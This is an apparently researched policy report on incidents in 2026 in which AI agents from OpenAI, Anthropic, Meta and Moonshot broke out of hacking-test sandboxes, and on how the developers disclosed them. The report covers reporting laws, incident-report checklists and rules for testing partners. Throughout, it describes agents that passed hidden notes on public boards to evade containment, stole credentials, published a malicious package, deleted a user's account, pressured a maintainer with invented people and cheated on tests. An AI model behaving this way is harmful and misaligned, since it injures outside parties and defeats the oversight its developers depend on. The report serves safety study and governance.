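The Act also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer with no duty to report a breach could therefore still break the law by publishing a misleading account of it.

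### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety. He argues that this makes the company a public nuisance. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices. Bonta does not need to prove a critical safety incident to bring this kind of claim, and the remedies could go well beyond SB 53's fines.

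Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that Bonta now calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. His office began investigating after the attack. OpenAI's staff saw warnings in May and June, and the company knew that agents were getting out of the sandbox, which supports him at least on that point. It is less clear whether anyone could have foreseen an attack on this scale.

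*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the complaint also alleges that OpenAI officials told Bonta's office they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but then refused to give detailed information about all the incidents they knew of. The state claims that OpenAI responded to subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties. If this is accurate, even an attorney general with subpoena power has struggled to get more than the public already had.

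OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office to share information. His last point contradicts the state's account, and a court may have to decide between them. The comparison with other labs has some basis, since Anthropic's models also reached real systems, but it does not rebut the claim that OpenAI misled people.

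The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes Bonta as calling the attack one of "80 known incidents", which doesn't mean 80 break-ins or 80 critical safety incidents. The figure also isn't comparable with the more than 100 organisations that OpenAI had notified by late September, since one incident can affect several organisations.

Other states have fewer tools. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces that the office has joined a coalition of 15 states seeking answers about the breach. The announcement says that OpenAI "released" the experimental model in July, but OpenAI was testing it internally. A law that covered only released products would have missed most of the attack.

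### The case for wider reporting

California's law followed advice from a group of academics whom the governor had asked for a report. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued for a system of adverse event reporting because even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious harm. Regulators would learn from the reports what goes wrong in practice and where they lack authority to act. But the group was considering the effects of AI after deployment. The breaches of 2026 mostly happened in training and testing, where there were no customers to notice a problem.

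One argument for collecting reports of near misses is early warning, which an OpenAI agent's failed attempt to reach outside files on 8 May could have given. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries routinely collect such reports, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) examined public information on 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

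Lemieux and Abouzeid add that a count of failures means little without a count of cases in which nothing went wrong. They praise the UK AI Security Institute for reporting that models took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, which lets readers calculate a rate. They also object that the developer controls the records, the labels and the timing of disclosure. A reporting duty would reduce that control only if somebody could check the figures.

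A practical objection is that nobody has settled what to count. Sidhu and colleagues ask where a near miss ends and an incident begins, and whether repeated failures are one incident or many. A regulator could reasonably record the attack on Hugging Face by about 700 agents as one incident or as several. Also, if developers had to report every blocked connection, the serious cases might get lost among thousands of trivial ones, and smaller companies would bear a burden that California's legislature wanted to spare them.

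A reporting duty can also discourage developers from looking for incidents. California's reporting deadline runs from when a developer discovers an incident, so a company faces no deadline for incidents in old transcripts it never searches. A wider definition of an incident would make this worse, because companies that do search would have more to report and explain. The law could counter this by requiring searches after a known breach, or by treating developers more leniently when they report their own near misses.

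Confidentiality is a harder trade-off. Developers are likely to be franker in a report that competitors, attackers and plaintiffs cannot read, and a detailed public account could help someone repeat the attack. But a confidential report does not help a company that an agent has hacked, or other developers using the same faulty test environment, unless officials warn them. The anonymised yearly reports in California and New York will come too late to serve as that warning.

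A better rule would base the duty to report on what the agent did and leave the damage to be assessed later. Developers could report any unauthorised action on someone else's system within days, tell the system's owner at the same time, and send the regulator quarterly totals of failed attempts. The Hugging Face intrusion and the malicious package would both require individual reports, without any need to argue first about catastrophic risk, and the 8 May attempt would be counted in a quarterly total.

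New York's original law was somewhat closer to this. The earlier text, held by the legal database Counsel Stack, counts a frontier model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as a safety incident if the event provides demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Lawyers could have argued at length over whether an event met that condition, but the law did not require deception or an injury. The governor then negotiated amendments with lawmakers, and the final version adopted California's narrower definition.

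New York may find it easier than California to widen its rules again. Wiley Rein notes that New York's new office can issue regulations, which could include further reporting requirements after a critical safety incident. Under the law, the office's yearly report is also supposed to recommend changes. California's Department of Technology must review its state's law every year too, but only the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", not the definition of a critical safety incident.

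## Publishing the developer's account: first notice, updates and technical report

OpenAI published its first notice of the Hugging Face incident on 21 July 2026, added to it on 28 and 29 July, discussed the incident in a conference talk on 5 August and issued a technical report on 26 August. Most of these statements also changed something in the earlier account, so anyone who quotes OpenAI on the incident should give the date of the statement.

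### The first notices

Hugging Face published first, on 16 July, three days after it shut the agents out. It told users that it had found no tampering with public models or datasets but was still working out whether the agents had reached customer data. It advised users to replace their access tokens. It did not know whose agents had broken in, but users did not need to know that to protect their accounts.

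On 21 July, OpenAI identified the intruder as a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", which it had been running in an internal test of hacking ability. According to OpenAI, the models were trying to get test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in a package proxy, then moved through OpenAI's research environment until they reached a machine with internet access.

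The notice did not give the dates of the attack or the number of agents involved. It did not mention the message board or any victim besides Hugging Face. OpenAI may not have understood all of this by 21 July, but it also left out the takeover of its package store, which its security staff had dealt with only two weeks earlier.

### The updates of 28 and 29 July

On 28 July, OpenAI added seven bullet points above the original text. It identified the package proxy as Artifactory and described the "pre-release" model as an internal prototype it had never meant to release. It also disclosed that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. The agents used one account to relay traffic and stage files, and another to store data. They only read from the other two.

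OpenAI did not name the four services. The cloud company Modal said the same day that an OpenAI agent had accessed its systems (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Hugging Face then edited its technical timeline to clarify that the agent had entered a Modal customer's unsecured application and that Modal's infrastructure was intact.

OpenAI's August report changes how two of its July statements read. OpenAI wrote on 28 July that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. In August it disclosed that some of the agents that attacked its own infrastructure on 19 July ran on a third model, from the same family as its next release, Astra. The 28 July statement was accurate only because it was limited to Hugging Face. OpenAI also wrote that it had deactivated the research prototype, but the next day it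 shut down one more checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family.

On 29 July, OpenAI added that the security company CrowdStrike was helping to validate its findings and that METR and Redwood Research would assess the models' behaviour. It still had not said when it realised that its agents were responsible.

### The Black Hat talk

Two OpenAI researchers, Michael Dalton and Eric Wallace, gave a forty-minute talk on 5 August at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. Their account started in early May instead of July, with agents beginning to leave notes for one another. They revealed the takeover of the package store that ended in the outage of 4 July, and described the attack on OpenAI's own systems, which continued until 19 July.

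The talk also explained how OpenAI realised that it was responsible from the credentials it had asked Hugging Face to revoke. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) reconstructed the sequence of events from the video.

Companies usually disclose security incidents in writing, but OpenAI gave these details on stage because the conference organisers had invited it, according to Forlini's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months leading up to Hugging Face* (2026). Without a text to check, journalists produced conflicting accounts. noze's *OpenAI and Hugging Face at Black Hat 2026* (2026) pointed out that SC Media's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) dated the takeover of the package store to 4–6 July, while The Register dated it to 26 June. Both dates are defensible, because agents became administrators on 26 June and staff opened an incident on 5 July.

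Confusion about which model was involved was more misleading. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) attributed the first exploit, on 26 May, to the research model behind the July attack. But in Willison's timeline, OpenAI did not begin training that "highly persistent" model until 11 June. Willison could not tell from the video whether the May run was training or an evaluation. OpenAI's report later described the May runs as training.

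The talk apparently left out how much OpenAI's staff had seen. In Willison's timeline, nobody at the company noticed the agents before the July outage, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that the agents had used the message board for months without employees knowing. Three weeks later, OpenAI disclosed that one team had seen the board in late May and that responders had identified it again on 27 June.

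### The technical report of 26 August

OpenAI published the technical report 36 days after the first notice. The report added the missed warnings, the agents' use of Hugging Face accounts in May, a description of the third model and a long table of dated events. It also replaced the July account of how the agents reached the internet. According to the report, they did so by making the package store send requests for them, and their movement through OpenAI's infrastructure was a separate activity that did not contribute to the Hugging Face intrusion.

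OpenAI published a companion blog post the same day, and some important facts are stated only there. The post states that OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors had not run on these evaluations, which readers of the technical report have to infer. The post also quotes the agents' reasoning and several of their messages, while the report quotes one short message, a request for a missing file, and adds an invented example. The two documents also differ on responsibility. The report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the post says they "should have".

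The technical report and the post also differ on motive. The report explains the intrusion as an attempt to find solutions online. In the post, OpenAI wrote that most agents already had the correct flag and were trying to satisfy a check on how they had obtained it, though OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Wijk and colleagues reached a similar view of the agents' aim. Someone who read only the technical report would get an explanation that OpenAI had partly abandoned.

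### Disclosures in September

OpenAI's August report did not mention that its agents had also used a public wiki as a message board, starting on 24 May. This became public in September. A moderator had noticed the messages in June and begun deleting them, and the agents made backup pages. SiliconANGLE reported that on 21 June visitors from OpenAI's network in San Francisco began browsing the wiki much as a person would, and that the editing stopped the next day. This suggests that somebody at OpenAI knew about the wiki two months before the August report.

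Another case involved an Australian government statistics portal. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) reports that OpenAI detected the event on 11 August, 15 days before it published the technical report, but did not disclose it until 24 September. In July, OpenAI had written that its models used exposed credentials on other services in "a small number of cases". By late September, it had notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity, though many of those cases may have been minor.

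Although the August report was about Hugging Face, OpenAI could easily have added that it had found other cases and was still looking into them.

### What incident reports usually leave out

OpenAI's omissions are common. Bouke audited 22 publicly documented incidents from January 2025 to September 2026 in which agents went, or tried to go, beyond what their operators had approved. Twelve happened during evaluations and six during internal tests. In three more, agents in training or under evaluation reached public services. Only one incident happened in ordinary use.

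For nine of the incidents, Bouke could not tell whether the agent could have completed its task within the rules. An agent that breaks out of a sandbox because its task is impossible is a different problem from one that breaks out because cheating is quicker. For most of the incidents that happened during evaluations, the developer did not say when it detected the incident, so readers cannot tell how long the agents went unnoticed.

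Five of the accounts do not mention whether the agent stopped or kept going. Only one shows whether the agent had a working way to stop. In it, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but the command was misconfigured and failed. The model tried to give up seven more times. If Anthropic had left out the misconfiguration, readers would reasonably have concluded that the model refused to stop.

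The reports also omit the number of attempts that the sandbox blocked. Nineteen of the 22 incidents involved an open route to the internet. An agent that got out through one on its first try is less worrying than one that spent days probing for it, but readers can't distinguish the two if a report describes only the successful attempt.

Bouke's audit has its own limits. Two readers working from the same sources agreed in only 55% of cases on whether the task was possible. They mostly disagreed about whether to infer an answer that the developer had not given, which partly supports Bouke's complaint. Recording one answer per incident also loses information. For example, Bouke records the Hugging Face agents as having continued, but OpenAI's post quotes several that declined to take part.

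Totals in a report let outsiders test a developer's explanation. OpenAI blamed impossible tasks for much of the agents' behaviour. Bouke takes OpenAI's figures for the never-solved tasks, which were 198 of the 898 but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board, and compares the rates at which unsolved and solved tasks came up:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as a solved one to appear on the board. This ratio supports OpenAI's explanation better than a few quoted messages would, but it doesn't prove that impossible tasks caused the behaviour, because agents also work longer on hard tasks.

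### A checklist for judging a report

Bouke's list of gaps says little about logs, software versions or training. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, start from the possible causes of an incident and work out what information an investigator would need to test each one. They divide the causes into three groups:

- system factors, such as the training data, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the software around the model;
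- contextual factors, such as the task, the tools and the information the agent found;
- cognitive errors, meaning failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly, with no assumption that the model thinks like a person.

Their example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email extract confidential data. The public advisories describe what happened but not why the model followed the email's instructions. It may have misclassified them as the user's, or correctly classified them as an attacker's and followed them anyway. Outsiders cannot tell which happened without the logs, so they cannot judge whether Microsoft's patch fixed the right problem.

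Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to include redacted logs, the exact model and system version, settings such as random seeds, and a description of each tool. They also want developers to keep the complete logs and a record of changes to the system for investigators who ask. The checklist below combines their recommendations with Bouke's and adds the decisions staff made, which mattered a great deal in OpenAI's case.

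| Item | What the report should give | OpenAI's report of 26 August |
|---|---|---|
| Models and safeguards | Exact versions, stage of development, and which safeguards were on or off | Mostly met |
| Instructions | The prompt, limits on time and computing, whether the task was possible, and whether the agent had a way to stop | Mostly missing |
| Timeline | Start, first sign noticed, staff decisions, containment and notification | Mostly met |
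| Systems and people affected | Owners, data, number of agents, and whom the developer has told | Partly met |
| Evidence kept | Surviving logs, transcripts and model versions, and how long the developer will keep them | Partly met |
| Causes | Faults in software, training, the task and human decisions | Partly met |
| Fixes | Changes already made and changes planned, with dates | Partly met |
| Unknowns | Records not yet searched and questions still open | Mostly missing |

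### Scoring the August report

OpenAI described the research model's size and purpose and listed the classifiers, system prompts and automatic reviewers that were missing. It did not identify the exact checkpoints or explain what alignment training the model had received. In *An OpenAI model left notes about how to evade containment*, outsiders had already asked about the alignment training of a model that left notes for other agents.

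The most serious omission is the prompt. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that ExploitGym comes with standard templates that a developer can use or change, and that OpenAI did not answer when a journalist asked about the omission. OpenAI's experiments suggest that the prompt matters, because the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI reran the test with the system prompt and surrounding software from one of its products. Readers cannot interpret that figure without seeing the original prompt. OpenAI's report also gives no sample size, and it attributes the improvement to ChatGPT's setup in one passage and to the setup of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in another.

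OpenAI wrote that the agents rarely gave up, but did not say whether they had a way to. In an experiment Bouke cites, GPT-5's cheating rate on contradictory coding tasks fell from 54% to 9% when it could flag a task for a human. If the ExploitGym agents had no such option, their persistence was partly due to a flaw in the test.

The timeline is the best part of the report. Its table has 69 entries, timed to the minute, so outsiders can calculate the delays from it. But the table leaves out the two occasions before July when staff noticed the agents and had a chance to stop them. The text mentions both, without giving a time of day.

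OpenAI gave the number of Hugging Face servers and code repositories that the agents reached, and it named Modal as another victim. It referred to a further affected company only as "Organization 1" and did not explain what became of the two read-only accounts it had mentioned in July. According to the table, the agents also took dozens of third-party API keys (passwords for programs) from Hugging Face, but OpenAI did not say whose they were. It also did not say how many agents took part; those figures come from Wijk and colleagues.

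Staff preserved the package store's files on 5 July and later moved the research model's checkpoints to restricted storage. They wiped the machines they knew the agents had compromised, but the report does not say whether they copied the disks first. SC Media reported in August that OpenAI was examining more than 7 billion logs, but the company has not said how long it will keep them. Apart from that one short message, the report includes no log extracts, whereas Hugging Face published lines of code and evidence from its systems.

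OpenAI explained the software flaws thoroughly and admitted that training had rewarded some of the cheating, but it said much less about people. Ezell and colleagues point to an aviation scheme that sorts causes into four levels: organisational influences, unsafe supervision, preconditions and unsafe acts. OpenAI's account covers preconditions and unsafe acts in detail, but it does not explain why on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June, or why the team that saw the board in May did not get it closed. OpenAI also called the incident the result of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", which is hard to accept because its agents had got online through the same package store six weeks earlier.

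The planned fixes are specific, but few have dates. OpenAI also lists several tools under the heading "Changes made" that it was still developing. The report has no list of open questions. It says in several places that OpenAI found "no evidence" of something, which is useful only if readers know where the company looked.

### Speed and accuracy

A developer that publishes immediately after an incident will get things wrong, but waiting until it understands the incident leaves victims exposed. OpenAI published its first notice only a day after connecting its agents to the intrusion. The notice got the central fact right. It made mistakes about how and why the agents got out, but nobody outside the company needed those details that day.

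A first notice can be limited to what other people need to act: which systems the agents reached, when, what the owners should do, and whether the agents are still running. Hugging Face's notice came close to this. The explanation can follow, with any early theory clearly labelled as one. OpenAI called its findings preliminary but also wrote that "all evidence" pointed to models fixated on solving the test.

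Outside investigations could also come in stages. According to The Decoder, METR has suggested that narrower first inquiries could establish basic facts sooner, with deeper work on causes to follow.

Corrections should be easy to see. OpenAI dated its updates and kept the phrase "pre-release model", which Axios had quoted on the first day, in the original text, so readers can follow the change. Hugging Face's correction about Modal was less visible, and a reader who had saved the earlier version might have gone on repeating an error that harmed another company. Anyone who relies on an incident notice should save a copy of the first version. For example, Axios quotes another sentence of OpenAI's notice in slightly different words from those now on the page, and without a saved copy nobody can tell whether Axios misquoted the sentence or OpenAI edited it without marking the change.

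### Reasons for withholding detail

Security is the most convincing reason for leaving something out. OpenAI waited a week to name Artifactory while it worked with the vendor on the flaw, and publishing a working exploit before customers can install a patch would put them at risk. Security no longer justifies withholding those details once a patch is available, and it never justified withholding staff decisions or the number of agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked OpenAI to release redacted records of the agents' actions. Hugging Face had largely done the same by publishing technical evidence about its own systems.

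Logs can also contain personal data and trade secrets. Ezell and colleagues propose that developers publish redacted logs and show investigators the complete ones on request. They add that developers have poor incentives to share some findings, so a company should not be the only judge of what is too sensitive. The companion post quotes the reasoning of OpenAI's models at length, so secrecy about that reasoning cannot explain the missing log extracts, though it might justify withholding details of the training methods.

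The August report does not mention litigation, but OpenAI disclosed that its lawyers had retained CrowdStrike and other experts to help them. American companies often arrange investigations this way to try to keep the findings from opponents in court. OpenAI had reason to be careful, since California sued it in November. But cautious wording in the technical report could have done little to help its legal position, because the blog post conceded on the same day that the warnings should have led to action. The arrangement also limits what readers can conclude from CrowdStrike's involvement. OpenAI wrote that the firm helped validate key findings but did not say which ones.

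OpenAI gave a different reason for its silence about the wiki. It said it had historically treated misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) "largely as a research question", to be written up in publications such as the system cards that accompany new models. It said its approach changed once misalignment began to have new kinds of effects in the real world. That may be an honest account of how the company worked, but a system card published months later would not have helped the wiki's moderator, who was already deleting the agents' messages in June.

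## Reporting breaches in tests built or run by outside partners

OpenAI ran ExploitGym on its own machines, so only it could stop the agents, and it was clearly responsible for telling Hugging Face. Responsibility is harder to assign when another organisation builds the test environment, because each side may assume that the other is watching. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems from tests built by Irregular, a Tel Aviv company that tests models' hacking ability. In the same weeks, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a breach in a test that it ran itself.

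### Anthropic's four incidents

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag tests. Every prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, and none listed the systems it was allowed to attack. But the internet was reachable by at least three routes. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.7's own container had a direct connection. In September, it added that Claude Mythos 5 had got out using credentials it found during the task, and that an early version of Opus 4.6 and an unreleased research model had gone through target machines that were online. Someone who checked only the agent's own machine would have found the connection in the Opus 4.7 test but could have missed the others.

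The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January 2026. The agent accidentally gave its target an IP address that conflicted with another machine's, which cut the target off and made the task impossible. After the command for giving up failed, the agent got into an outside party's machine, found a password in a file there and used it to become an administrator. It collected more credentials, changed settings to make the system easier to enter and read one person's personal information. Nobody stopped the run, which ended when the agent used up its token budget, the limit on how much text it could process.

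Opus 4.7 had to find the name of someone who used a made-up company's chat application. In four runs it got stuck, searched more widely and found a real company with almost the same name. In the worst run, it downloaded every user's email address, deleted one user's account and copied chat histories. Anthropic's July post mentioned credentials and several hundred rows of data, but the deletion became public only in September. Anthropic may have told the company privately before then. If it did not, the company had no reason to look for missing records.

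A document in the test told the fictional company's staff to install a Python package that did not exist. Mythos 5 registered that name on PyPI and published its own malicious code under it. PyPI's security systems removed the package within an hour. Anthropic later concluded that all 15 systems that installed it belonged to security vendors, which routinely open new packages in isolation to check them. Anthropic counted only one affected organisation, the vendor whose database the agent entered. In September it wrote that it had notified all affected parties, but did not say whether that included the owners of the other 14 systems.

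The environment shut down the research model's target machine on schedule after 24 hours. The model then scanned about 9,000 other targets, broke into one company's web application through basic flaws and installed a script for controlling it remotely. It stopped once it identified the company as real. Anthropic originally wrote in its September post that the model had entered several neighbouring systems. It corrected this to one on 10 September, but a chart in the post still uses the plural "hosts".

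Anthropic began notifying Irregular and the organisations affected by the three later incidents on Monday 27 July, three days after identifying them. That is fairly quick, although a company whose credentials are in someone else's logs would prefer to hear the same day. The wait was much longer when counted from the attacks themselves. The party that Opus 4.6 attacked in January was not told until August at the earliest.

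### One faulty environment, three developers

On 29 July, two days after Anthropic's notice, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet from Irregular's tests. OpenAI wrote on 4 August that, in one test, a model mistook a real website for its fictional target and exploited a basic flaw in it, and that the model also found credentials and used them to operate the site.

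Meta followed with its own disclosure on 5 August. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes Meta's statement that its model exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service after a misconfiguration by Irregular gave the model internet access. A letter to Meta from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1. Meta would not tell NPR (2026) anything more about what the model did. Its statement places the breach in this group but has too little detail for outsiders to judge how Meta handled it.

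Irregular's post *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains how the real website became a target. Irregular's engineers had chosen a name for a fictional company and checked it for clashes, but missed a little-known domain. Models belonging to several of its customers then attacked that domain. During its attack, Opus 4.7 found accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left. Each developer could describe only its own runs, so the victim needed Irregular to provide a full account of the attack. Irregular wrote that it had made sure the affected parties were notified, but gave no dates.

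The overlap also makes the incidents hard to count. Irregular traced the problem to a single test scenario and wrote that every later disclosure concerned the issue Anthropic had already described. But Anthropic's four incidents came from four different challenges. Irregular may have been referring only to the clash of names, which takes up most of its post. Adding up the developers' disclosures would count the same victim more than once, and relying on Irregular's description would leave out the malicious package and the January break-in.

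The companies also describe the mistake differently. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Anthropic cited both a misconfiguration and a "misunderstanding" with its partner, and listed checks that either company could have made. Irregular called the access unintentional, but said realistic tests sometimes need the internet. It promised to document each challenge's setup more clearly with its customers. This suggests that the companies had no clear shared record of which connections should be open.

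Frontier Security, a US research firm, reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had bypassed a sandbox, and Moonshot did not immediately comment, according to Reuters' *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say*. This case differs from breaches in tests by outside partners because anyone can download Kimi K3, so a tester needs no contract with Moonshot and has to handle a breach alone. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the sandbox came from AISI, so AISI needed to hear about the flaw at least as much as Moonshot did.

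### The AI Security Institute's test

According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, AISI had left internet access open so that the agents could download tools as a human attacker would. It ran seven models on two simulated networks, 122 times in all. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, all between 25 and 28 July.

Both of Sol's actions came from one run, so the other nine affected runs were Mythos 5's. That makes 9 of 43 runs (21%) for Mythos 5 and 1 of 35 (3%) for Sol. The comparison is rough because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used. According to OpenAI, the Sol agent reused an access token that another developer's agent had left exposed. A developer that received only its own model's transcripts would have seen the token being exposed or reused, but not both.

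In the most serious case, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. According to Willison's description of a diagram in AISI's technical report, a member of the public who was suspicious opened the code in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. AISI found no real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

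On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff terminated every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. AISI responded much faster than OpenAI did to its alert of 19 July, but the agents had begun taking unsanctioned actions on 25 July. By the time AISI stopped the run, somebody on GitHub had already warned publicly that the code was malware.

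AISI told GitHub before publishing, and worked with the company to remove what the agent had left and notify the users the agent had contacted. It told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after the alert and one day before publication. By then AISI had shut everything down, so OpenAI could not have reduced the harm, but with earlier notice it could have started searching its other outside tests for the same behaviour. A partner's delay can also postpone a legal deadline, because California's 15-day reporting period starts at discovery.

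OpenAI's post of 4 August includes details missing from AISI's summary. The prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. OpenAI also said that Sol had exposed a server carrying attack code to the public internet. The setup did not work, and OpenAI knew of no evidence that any outside system had contacted the server.

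| Test | Who noticed, and when | When testing stopped | When the other party heard | When owners of affected systems heard | First public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular's, with three Claude models | Anthropic, 23–24 July | 23 July | Irregular, 27 July | From 27 July | Anthropic, 30 July |
| Irregular's, with early Opus 4.6 | Anthropic, August | Run had long ended | No date given | No date given | Anthropic, September |
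| Irregular's, with OpenAI models | Irregular, by 29 July | No date given | OpenAI, 29 July | No date given | OpenAI, 4 August |
| Irregular's, with a Meta model | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Meta, 5 August |
| AISI's, with Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI, 28 July | Within an hour of the alert | OpenAI, 3 August; Anthropic, no date given | GitHub, before publication; others, no date given | AISI and OpenAI, 4 August |

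### Anthropic's requirements for partners

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models after the incidents. On 31 August, Anthropic announced that the tests had resumed under new rules, and that it had asked every organisation testing such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to them:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default. Its only outside connection goes to the model itself, the access keys stay outside the sandbox, and somebody verifies this setup before every evaluation.
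- Before the test, the model tries to break out under close human supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The partner also confirms that the task has a solution.
- The prompt lists the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. It phrases limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as facts about the environment.
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run. If the agent goes out of scope, the monitor alerts a human and ends the exercise.

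A sealed network would have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents. Checking that each task had a solution would have helped less, because Opus 4.6 and the research model both lost their targets partway through. A working command for abandoning a broken task might have helped more than that check. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with such a command, the agent used it every time within four turns of finding its target gone. The August rules don't mention a command like this.

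A test like AISI's would need an exception to the rule on internet access. Anthropic plans to work out with the evaluator, case by case, whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope. This condition is sensible, and AISI's July setup would not have met it because AISI had no system designed to monitor the evaluation as it ran.

The rules deal almost entirely with preventing and stopping a breach. They don't specify how long a partner must keep its logs, how soon it must tell Anthropic about a breach, who contacts the victims or who may publish. They also don't specify who verifies the sandbox, which matters when both companies have already overlooked an open connection.

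### What a contract should settle

The contract should name one party to control the network and include a list of every connection the test needs. The other party should then check the list against the real environment, starting from each machine the agent might reach. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a paper on securing such tests, argues that the evaluation environment is "part of the threat model, not neutral test apparatus". The other party has to repeat the check because, as Irregular points out, people register new domains all the time, so a harmless fictional name can become a real one.

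Somebody also has to watch the run and have the power to end it. Irregular reasonably says this is difficult because it typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, and ordinary monitoring tools flag most of what a hacking agent is supposed to do. The incidents also occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. But an outside connection from a network that should have none can be detected without judging the agent's intentions. An automatic cut-off could end those runs, and whoever is on duty should be able to stop the others without first calling the client.

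Logs are often split between the two organisations, with one holding transcripts of the model's reasoning and actions and the other holding network records of its connections. The contract should require both to keep their records for a fixed period, probably at least a year. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after six months, it could have lost the evidence of the January incident before anyone looked for it.

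The contract should also settle in advance who may read the logs. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the terms AISI had to agree with Anthropic after its incident. A few researchers on each side could study the unredacted transcripts, and a larger group could see redacted ones. Irregular has also recommended making such arrangements ahead of time.

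The simplest rule for notifying victims is that whoever first identifies an affected system's owner warns that owner within a day. If several developers' models have hit the same system, the partner should coordinate the notices. The partner also needs permission to warn its other clients about a faulty environment without revealing who found the fault. Irregular took two days to tell OpenAI, which is reasonable, but a strict confidentiality clause could have made that warning a breach of contract.

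Developers usually have the most control at the publication stage. METR (2026) noted at the top of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post. This requirement is easier to defend for a routine evaluation that draws on confidential information than for an incident report, where the developer would be approving an account of its own failure. Irregular deliberately did not comment publicly until its relevant customers had. A better contract would let each party publish the facts after a fixed period and limit the other's objections to security details, personal data and genuine trade secrets.

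OpenAI announced on 4 August that it would review many of these points in its own outside testing, including scope, requests for internet access, monitoring, stop conditions and incident notification.

### When the evaluator is also the site of the breach

Developers hire Irregular to judge whether their models are dangerous. Its post *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes testing an earlier Meta model on its proprietary benchmarks. ComplexDiscovery, a legal technology news site, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are all Irregular's clients. After the breaches, Irregular therefore had to explain a failure in its own environment without offending the clients whose models had done the hacking.

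It concluded that the clash of names showed nothing particularly notable about any model's capabilities or behaviour, partly because the real site had weak security. That may be right about capabilities, but it is much less convincing about behaviour, because Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real, while Anthropic's research model stopped in another of Irregular's tests. In July, Anthropic also described the incidents as closer to an operational failure, but it withdrew that reading in September after a longer study found misalignment as well. Explaining the incidents as an innocent setup error suited both the developer and the partner, so their early agreement was weak evidence that nothing else had gone wrong.

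The breach may also make the agent's score misleading, because internet access gives the agent tools and information that the test was supposed to withhold. Any developer that used results from the faulty environment to decide whether to release a model should check whether those results still hold.

As a government body, AISI does not need to keep clients as a contractor does, though it still depends on developers for access to models with the filters off. It was more open than Irregular about its own part. It admitted that some prompts had wrongly led agents to believe the task could not be solved within the rules, and that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. But its November study with Anthropic covered only the models' behaviour and left AISI's security changes to a separate publication.

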